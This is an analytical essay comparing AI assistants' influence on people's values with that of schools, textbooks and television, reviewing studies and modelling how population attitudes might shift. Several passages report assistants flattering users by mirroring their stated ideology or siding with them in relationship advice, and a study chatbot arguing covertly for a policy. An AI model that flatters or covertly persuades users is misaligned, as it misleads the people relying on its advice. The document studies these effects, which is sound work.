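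The study doesn't show that assistants undervalue other people, because it compared the models with an even split rather than with human advisers. Many people who ask strangers about a friendship do so because the friend has treated them badly. A sensible adviser might often tell them to leave, and each such answer would count against connection. The models also had to pick one option without explaining it, whereas an assistant in ordinary use can discuss both. Newer models have since replaced all three, and nobody knows whether the newer ones show the same pattern.

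### A preference for existing policies

Chatbots seem to favour whatever public policy is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (2026), of the University of Waterloo, report this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

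Wynes and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios of this kind and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new.

In the study, the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages alone would give odds about 4.5 times higher, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares similar cases. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

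The result also fits earlier work on moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. Rewording a question could also flip their recommendation.

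The way a chatbot frames options can affect what people choose, though the effect depends on the decision. In one scenario from *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), presenting a college as the status quo raised the share of participants who chose it from 53% to 70%. The same framing had no significant effect on how people chose to invest.

An adviser can lean towards both growth and existing policy, for example by encouraging someone to change jobs while being cautious about changing the law. But the two leanings would affect a population differently. The leaning towards growth would push people everywhere in the same direction, as a textbook does. The leaning towards existing policy would favour one rule in Sweden and the opposite rule in Texas, so it would slow change and preserve differences between places. Most of the governments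 that rewrote schoolbooks wanted instead to replace what people already believed.

### One leaning, many versions

Assistants also tend to favour the West. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarizes a study in which four chatbots' answers on environmental problems favoured Western scientific perspectives and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. Those models are out of date, but the newer studies of Indian writers and of models' factual claims found a similar tendency.

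However, users can change the answers they get. *Greener Than Humans* (2026) examined 31 models and found that they often took progressive positions on the environment but shifted to mirror a user's stated ideology. A conservative who mentions politics may therefore get quite different answers from one who doesn't. Chinese pupils read the same paragraph about state-owned companies in their politics textbook whatever their parents thought. Assistants share default positions more than fixed content, and sycophancy makes their answers vary further.

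### Who controls the content

China comes closest to treating assistants like textbooks. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

The United States has relied on its power as a customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. The order doesn't cover what companies offer everyone else, but a company might prefer to build one model for government and public use, and then the order would affect ordinary users too.

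Elsewhere, companies make most of the decisions. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and instructs its models to serve what people value, within limits it sets. This rule affects more than a billion people, and OpenAI can change it.

Such changes can be quick. When Anthropic found that Claude too readily took users' side in 25% of conversations about relationships, it wrote artificial scenarios to train the model. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. In tests on relationship advice, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, though Anthropic cautions that other things also changed between the two models. Even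 so, Anthropic could revise Claude's relationship advice in a single release, while France spent more than a decade training new teachers for its schools.

This control is less complete than a ministry's was. An inspector could read a whole textbook, but a company can only sample a model's answers. Probably nobody at these companies decided that existing policies deserve more support than new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that models' values may come from the training text or from the people who rate their answers. Several companies also compete for users, so no single authority outside China comes close to deciding what all assistants tell people.

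### Authority and trust

A teacher in nineteenth-century France had the state's backing and could hit a pupil for speaking Breton. An assistant cannot punish anyone, so whatever authority it has comes from people's belief that it gives good answers. Many people do believe this. Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found people are very likely to adopt AI guidance on both minor and serious matters. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people trusted moral advice from a language model at least as much as an ethicist's.

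But people argue with assistants more freely than most pupils could with teachers. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships and in about 15% of those on other personal matters. In the Stanford study, people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. Participants in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, however, rarely edited what the AI wrote for them, perhaps because people in a paid study had less reason to care.

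Children do not seem especially attached to chatbots. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoyed it a lot. Only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. Viewers in Brazil named their children after soap opera characters, which suggests they were much more attached to the shows. People may still trust a chatbot for facts, as they trust a dictionary, without wanting to live by what it says.

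### Exams and jobs

French spread partly because speaking it brought economic rewards. Using AI assistants also brings rewards at work, and 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for work tasks, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

People are rewarded for using the assistant, though, not for sharing its leanings. An accountant can have Claude draft a report every day without coming to care more about personal growth. No school or employer seems to test whether people agree with a chatbot. Style may be an exception, since a pupil who hands in polished, AI-assisted prose could get a better mark than one who doesn't. Even if that led people to write alike, it would give them little reason to hold the same values.

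### Language and classmates

An assistant might weaken the case for a common language. A Breton farmer in 1880 needed French, or a neighbour who knew it, to read a letter from an official. His descendants could ask a chatbot to translate the letter. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes people using ChatGPT as an editor, translator and critic more than as an author. Speakers of small languages may still lose out, because assistants have more information about the world as English speakers describe it. But this pressure is much weaker than that from a teacher who forbids a child's mother tongue.

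Schools also put children among classmates who were learning the same things, and Fouka's point about friends applies to an identity that a school promotes too. A chatbot conversation has no classmates, so a teenager who picks up a view there has to find out alone whether friends will admire it or laugh at it. Friends who use assistants with the same leanings may well agree, but they will not have learned the view together.

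### What schools lacked

An assistant can spend an hour in private on one child's reasons for disagreeing, which a teacher with forty pupils could not do. Unlike the German Lutherans in Ohio, who knew what they had to make up for, parents today may not know what a chatbot told their daughter about leaving home, so they have less chance to respond to it.

Some people who consult an assistant in private also consult others. In 22% of the personal conversations that Anthropic analysed, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. The true share is probably higher, since few people list everyone they have talked to. But Anthropic notes that it cannot tell from a transcript whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would otherwise have asked. This second gap matters because an assistant removes a source of vertical transmission if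 it replaces a mother's advice, but not if it replaces a web search.

Assistants can also help adults while they write, even with letters to friends, which no teacher could correct every evening. Around two-thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 ChatGPT study asked for changes to text the user had supplied, so most of these people had already put something into words. That should protect them a little from the interrupted thinking that Bhat and colleagues observed, though an assistant can still alter a finished argument.

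| Mechanism | Schools | AI assistants in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Attendance laws and punishments | Mostly voluntary; some schools provide them and others ban them | Mostly absent |
| Formative years | Nearly all children | Over a third of American nine-year-olds and most teenagers have used one | Present |
| Hours of exposure | About 1,000 a year, some devoted to civic or political lessons | About an hour on days of use, with little of it on personal guidance | Partial |
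| Same content for all | One approved textbook | Similar leanings, but answers vary with the user | Partial |
| Authority and trust | Teachers with the state's backing | Many people trust the advice, and many argue with it | Partial |
| Exams and jobs | Rewards for learning the language or the official answer | Rewards for using the tool, not for sharing its leanings | Mostly absent |
| Shared language | One language of instruction | Many languages, with a bias towards English sources and Western styles | Partial |
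| Peer group | Classmates learn together | Users usually talk to it alone | Absent |
| Central control | A ministry, with inspectors | A few companies and, in China, the state | Present, but divided |
| Private dialogue | Rare | Normal | New |
| Help at the moment of writing | Only in class | Available whenever people write | New |
| Users of every age | Mainly children | Children and adults at once | New |

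## Speed, persistence and resistance compared in numbers

Talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes changed Americans' value priorities more than three years of new politics textbooks changed Chinese students' trust in their government. But Rahman and colleagues found that the chatbot's effect had almost disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes. The textbooks' effect was still present years after students left school.

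The table gives effects in standard deviations (d) where the data allow it.

| Influence | Outcome | Effect (d) | Delay before measurement | What remained later | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French schools after 1833 | Village speech closer to French | At least 0.6 | About 65 years | French became the common language | No sign of backlash |
| Ban on German in Indiana and Ohio | Volunteering for the army | 7 percentage points lower | About 20 years | Unknown | Backlash |
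| Childhood under Nazi rule | Hostility to Jews | 0.2 to 0.3 | 51 and 61 years | The effect is itself what remained | Weaker effect where antisemitic parties had won few votes before 1914 |
| East German communism | Support for state provision | 0.4 to 0.5 | 7 years after reunification | 0.1 to 0.3 after 27 years | Unknown |
| Tanzanian villages and lessons | National over ethnic identity | 0.23 | About 20 years | The effect is itself what remained | No widespread backlash |
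| New Chinese textbooks | Views of government | 0.16 to 0.25 | Up to 4 years | No sign of fading | Identity hardly moved |
| Brazilian soap operas | Chance of giving birth in a year | 0.6 percentage points lower | Within about a year | Lasted ten years, with the channel still on air | None seen |
| Slanted writing assistant | View of social media | 0.19 to 0.22 | Minutes | Unknown | Warnings did not reliably help in a later experiment |
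| Chatbot as thinking partner | Personal over social focus | 0.37 to 0.51 | Minutes | Near zero one task later | Unknown |
| Chatbot arguing for leniency | Moral ratings of single acts | About 0.4 | Minutes | Perhaps still there after two weeks | Unknown |
| Chatbot praising social media | View of social media | 0.17 | Minutes | 0.10 after three weeks | Unknown |
| Chatbot arguing openly | View of basic income | 0.36 | Minutes | Unknown | Unknown |
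| Chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks | View of basic income | 0.03 | Up to eight weeks | Seems to fade within days | Users rated it as more biased |

The East German figures give the gap in standard deviations of an underlying attitude. This assumes that the attitude follows a bell curve and that yes-or-no answers reflect it. A small d can still matter a great deal. The same conversion would give the soap operas' effect on births a d of only 0.04, although that effect was about as large as the effect of two more years of schooling.

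### Entries that cannot be compared

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the effects were measured at different delays. Voigtländer and Voth measured the effect of Nazi rule half a century later, whereas most of the AI figures come from within minutes of people using a chatbot. A fair comparison would need either a survey of German children in 1939 or a survey of today's chatbot users in 2076.

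The comparison groups differ too. Chinese students who used the old textbooks also took a government-designed politics course, so Cantoni and colleagues measured the effect of changing the course's content. The effect of having such a course at all could be much larger. Similarly, the comparison group in the thinking-partner experiment read an AI-written text instead of chatting, so the experiment didn't measure any effect of the text itself.

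Even the standard deviations measure different things. Blanc and Kubo compared villages in France, and speech doesn't vary between villages in the same way that values vary between people. The Tanzanian figure is the effect of one additional standard deviation of resettlement, so it depends on how much resettlement varied between districts.

The most confusing figures come from the moral-judgement experiment in Hong Kong. Teng and colleagues report values of d as high as 2.27 in their text, or 2.07 in their abstract, which would make the effect of five minutes with a chatbot several times as large as that of a childhood under the Nazis. They calculated these values from repeated ratings by the same people, and seem to have left out the stable differences between people that make up much of an ordinary standard deviation. The table instead divides the half-point fall in ratings after the chatbot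 argued for leniency by 1.2 points, the spread of people's first ratings of the scenarios with harmless conversations.

Persuasion rates avoid some of these problems because they need no standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues compare the Chinese textbooks' median rate of 8% with earlier estimates of 3–8% for the American channel Fox News and 4–5% for Serbian radio heard in Croatia. An independent Russian television station had a rate of 8% for its support of opposition parties but 65% for its message against the governing party. The 2023 co-writing experiment gives a rate of 15%, because favourable suggestions persuaded 10 of every 65 people who would not otherwise have said social media was good for society. However, the experiment measured opinions minutes after participants finished writing, while the Chinese students had years to forget what they had read.

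Resistance is the hardest of the three to compare. The strongest partisan warning reduced a chatbot's persuasion by 28%, and a general warning about manipulation reduced it by about half. The ban on German in Ohio and Indiana backfired and strengthened people's German identity. These results don't mean that people resist assistants less than they resisted schools, because families need years to build the kind of backlash that Fouka (2023) describes, such as organizing Sunday schools, and a half-hour experiment is too short to capture it.

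### A slow shift through new generations

Two simple calculations show how a population's average might move. In the first, an institution changes only people who are growing up. The assumptions are:

- Adults are aged 18 to 78, with equal numbers at every age.
- Everyone who turns 18 from now on differs from older adults by 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction.
- The difference lasts for life.
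- People who are already adults do not change.

The shift in the average after t years, up to 60, is then:

shift = 0.3 × t/60

After ten years, a sixth of adults belong to the new generations and the average has moved by 0.05. The shift reaches 0.1 after twenty years and 0.3 after sixty. A difference of 0.3 per cohort is a generous assumption for AI assistants, because it matches the larger estimate for children who grew up under a regime that controlled their schools and youth clubs. If each new cohort differed by 0.2, roughly the effect of the Chinese textbooks on views of government, the average would move by 0.03 in ten years.

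### A faster shift among users of every age

The second calculation lets assistants influence adults as well as children, but assumes that the influence wears off:

- Half of the population uses assistants (u = 0.5).
- Each month of use moves a user by 0.02 standard deviations (m = 0.02).
- A tenth of a user's accumulated shift fades each month (f = 0.1).
- All assistants push in the same direction (a = 1).
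- People who don't use assistants do not change.

After t months, the population's average has moved by:

shift = u × a × (m/f) × [1 − (1 − f)ᵗ]

A user has moved by 0.02 after the first month. During the second, a tenth of this fades and another 0.02 is added, bringing the shift to 0.038. The shift stops growing at 0.2, where the tenth that fades each month equals the 0.02 added. With half the population unaffected, the average settles at 0.1. It reaches half that level in seven months and 0.09 within two years. On an issue that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.1 would turn a 50–50 split into 54–46.

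Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 over eight weeks when their chatbot argued covertly for basic income, which is slightly below the assumed 0.02 a month. But their chatbot was trying to persuade people, and an ordinary assistant usually isn't. They also found no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect accumulated, so this assumption may be generous as well.

The shift through new generations would last much longer than the shift among assistant users if the influence stopped. Suppose that after ten years schools go back to their old lessons and people give up their assistants. The shift among assistant users would halve every seven months and be almost gone in two years. The shift through new generations would stay at 0.05 for another fifty years, until the first people it affected reached the end of the adult age range.

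### Which assumption matters most

In the formula, doubling the fading rate has the same effect on the final result as halving the number of users. Some assumptions could plausibly be further from their starting values than others.

| Change to one assumption | Shift after two years | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1% fades each month | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 60% fades each month | 0.017 | 0.017 |
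| A quarter of the population uses assistants | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Everyone uses assistants | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Assistants push three-quarters of users one way and the rest the other way | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Assistants push half of users each way | 0 | 0 |

The number of users can at most double the result, but raising the fading rate from 1% to 60% divides it by 60. Measured fading rates span an even wider range than those in the table. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, 58% to 64% of the initial effect disappeared within a month. The effect of the chatbot that praised social media faded at about 54% a month. But the gap between East and West Germans shrank by only 0.1% to 0.6% a month from 1997 to 2017, depending on the question.

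For influence like that in the chatbot experiments, a final shift of about 0.02 is more realistic than 0.1. With 60% fading, the influence would have to add 0.12 each month, rather than 0.02, to reach 0.1.

An effect may also fade quickly at first and then more slowly, so part of it can last for decades. Fading slowed in Germany after the years that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln studied. The gap between East and West in views on who should provide for the sick shrank by 37% from 1997 to 2002, but by only 13% over the next fifteen years.

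The result would change considerably if 5% of each month's push never faded. A user would then gain a lasting 0.001 a month, or 0.12 in ten years, and the population's average would move by a lasting 0.06, slightly more than in the calculation with new generations. Kiley and Vaisey's panels suggest that the lasting part is close to zero for most adult attitudes, but an experiment could hardly distinguish an effect of 0.001 from zero. A simple comparison would need almost 16 million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

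Of the assumptions behind this result, only agreement between assistants could reduce it to zero if wrong. On the evidence so far, the leading assistants agree closely. Rahman and colleagues gave the average shift in each group as a direction on Schwartz's circle of values, with openness to change at 0° and self-enhancement at 270°. The directions were 300° for ChatGPT, 298° for Claude and 290° for Gemini. Shifts in these three directions add up to more than 99% of what they would if the directions were identical. Each direction is uncertain by about 20° either way, but even two shifts 40° apart would add up to 94% of what they would in the same direction.

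The task may partly explain that agreement, because all the participants discussed dilemmas between personal interests and obligations. Rahman and colleagues also cite work showing that the values a model expresses in everyday use partly mirror the user's own. If every company's assistant encouraged ambition in ambitious people and caution in cautious ones, the agreement score would still be close to zero.

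### Shifts that last an hour or two weeks

If a shift vanishes within an hour, it can't accumulate from month to month. The population's average then depends on how many people are still affected by a recent conversation at any moment. Suppose that a relevant conversation moves a user by 0.4, roughly the immediate effect in both the thinking-partner and the Hong Kong experiments. Suppose also that the shift keeps its full strength until it vanishes, and that another conversation renews it without adding to it. As before, half of the population uses assistants, which all push the same way.

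| How long the shift lasts | One relevant conversation a month | One a week | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Three days | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Two weeks | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first row is close to the thinking-partner result, though an hour is generous for an effect that had nearly gone after a six-minute task. The middle row is based on Teng and colleagues' report that when people conform to other people's views, the change typically disappears within about three days. The last row matches the two weeks for which they say their own effect persisted.

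Few people would have a values-related conversation with an AI assistant every day. In Anthropic's data, people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with Claude. At that rate, someone who has one conversation a day would ask for such guidance about once every seventeen days, and rarely about the same value twice in a row.

The two-week figures are also much less reliable than the one-hour figures, because regression to the mean could explain part of the effect that seemed to last in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards strictness. If assistants did this to a whole population, they would mostly make people's views more alike, and the average might hardly change.

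A shift in values that lasts an hour could still matter if people make a decision during it. Someone who accepts a job in another city right after talking to a chatbot will still live there when their priorities have returned to normal. Assistants might therefore influence millions of decisions while surveys of values showed no change.

### Why multiplying by the number of users misleads

Teng and colleagues warn that with billions of people relying on chatbots, "even subtle effects can lead to large accumulative changes with time". This is true only if the effects accumulate. With more users, a shift reaches more people, but each person's shift is no larger and lasts no longer. If a billion people each shift by 0.02 for an afternoon, the population's average shifts by at most 0.02, and that change may be gone by the next morning.

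The basic-income experiment shows that multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations can greatly overestimate the total shift in opinion. One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36, and people in the covert group had two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. That would predict a shift of around 0.9, but the actual shift was 0.034. The covert conversations contained much less about basic income than the open ones, but the same is true of most conversations people have with assistants.

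Laboratory effects also depend on what the comparison group does. Participants without a chatbot usually write alone or read a short text. Outside the laboratory, someone without a chatbot might ask a sister or search the web, and either could push them in the same direction. The assistant's real effect is then only the difference between its influence and that of the sister or the search. Repeated arguments probably also have less effect each time, since a person who has heard the case for basic income many times has little left to learn from hearing it again.

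The calculation above could also underestimate the shift, because it leaves out people who never open a chatbot. Users may pass some of the influence on to them, as Röttger and colleagues' results for readers suggest. If non-users moved a quarter as much as users, the final shift would be 0.125 instead of 0.1. This correction is small compared with those for fading or for assistants that push in different directions.

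### Looking for the shift in surveys

The two calculations imply different survey results. If assistants shift values mainly through new generations, young adults' answers should move away from those of older people, whose answers should stay the same. If assistants influence users of every age, users' answers should change in every age group within a couple of years of starting to use them, and some of that change should already be visible in 2026.

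Two national surveys of about 1,900 people each would be enough to detect a shift of 0.09 standard deviations in two years. Such a shift would be unusually fast. Between 1997 and 2017, West Germans moved towards state provision by 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations, or less than 0.03 every two years. But the surveys could not show that assistants had caused the shift, because prices, wars and elections also affect everybody at once.

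Comparing age groups would help a little. In February 2026, 54% of Americans under 30 used chatbots to search for information, compared with 20% of those aged 65 or older. Under the starting assumptions, the younger group's average should eventually move by 0.11 and the older group's by 0.04. To detect that difference, researchers would need to survey about 6,800 people from each age group both before and after the shift. Even then, young people might have moved further for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

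Randomized experiments avoid this problem. Velez and colleagues' study is a small-scale test of the second calculation, because people used the chatbot for whatever they liked over eight weeks. Its results fit a shift that fades in days much better than one that loses a tenth of its size each month. But the study covered one policy and one chatbot, and a longer trial might find a lasting effect too small to detect in eight weeks.

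New York's moratorium on AI in schools offers another possible test. If it lowered the share of pupils who use assistants by 20 percentage points, then on the same assumptions, the pupils' average values would differ from those of similar pupils elsewhere by 0.04 standard deviations. Researchers would need to survey nearly 10,000 pupils in each group to detect this, and the moratorium covers more than enough children for that. But if most of them use a chatbot at home instead, assistant use will hardly differ between the two groups, and researchers will find no difference in values whether or not assistants change what children value.
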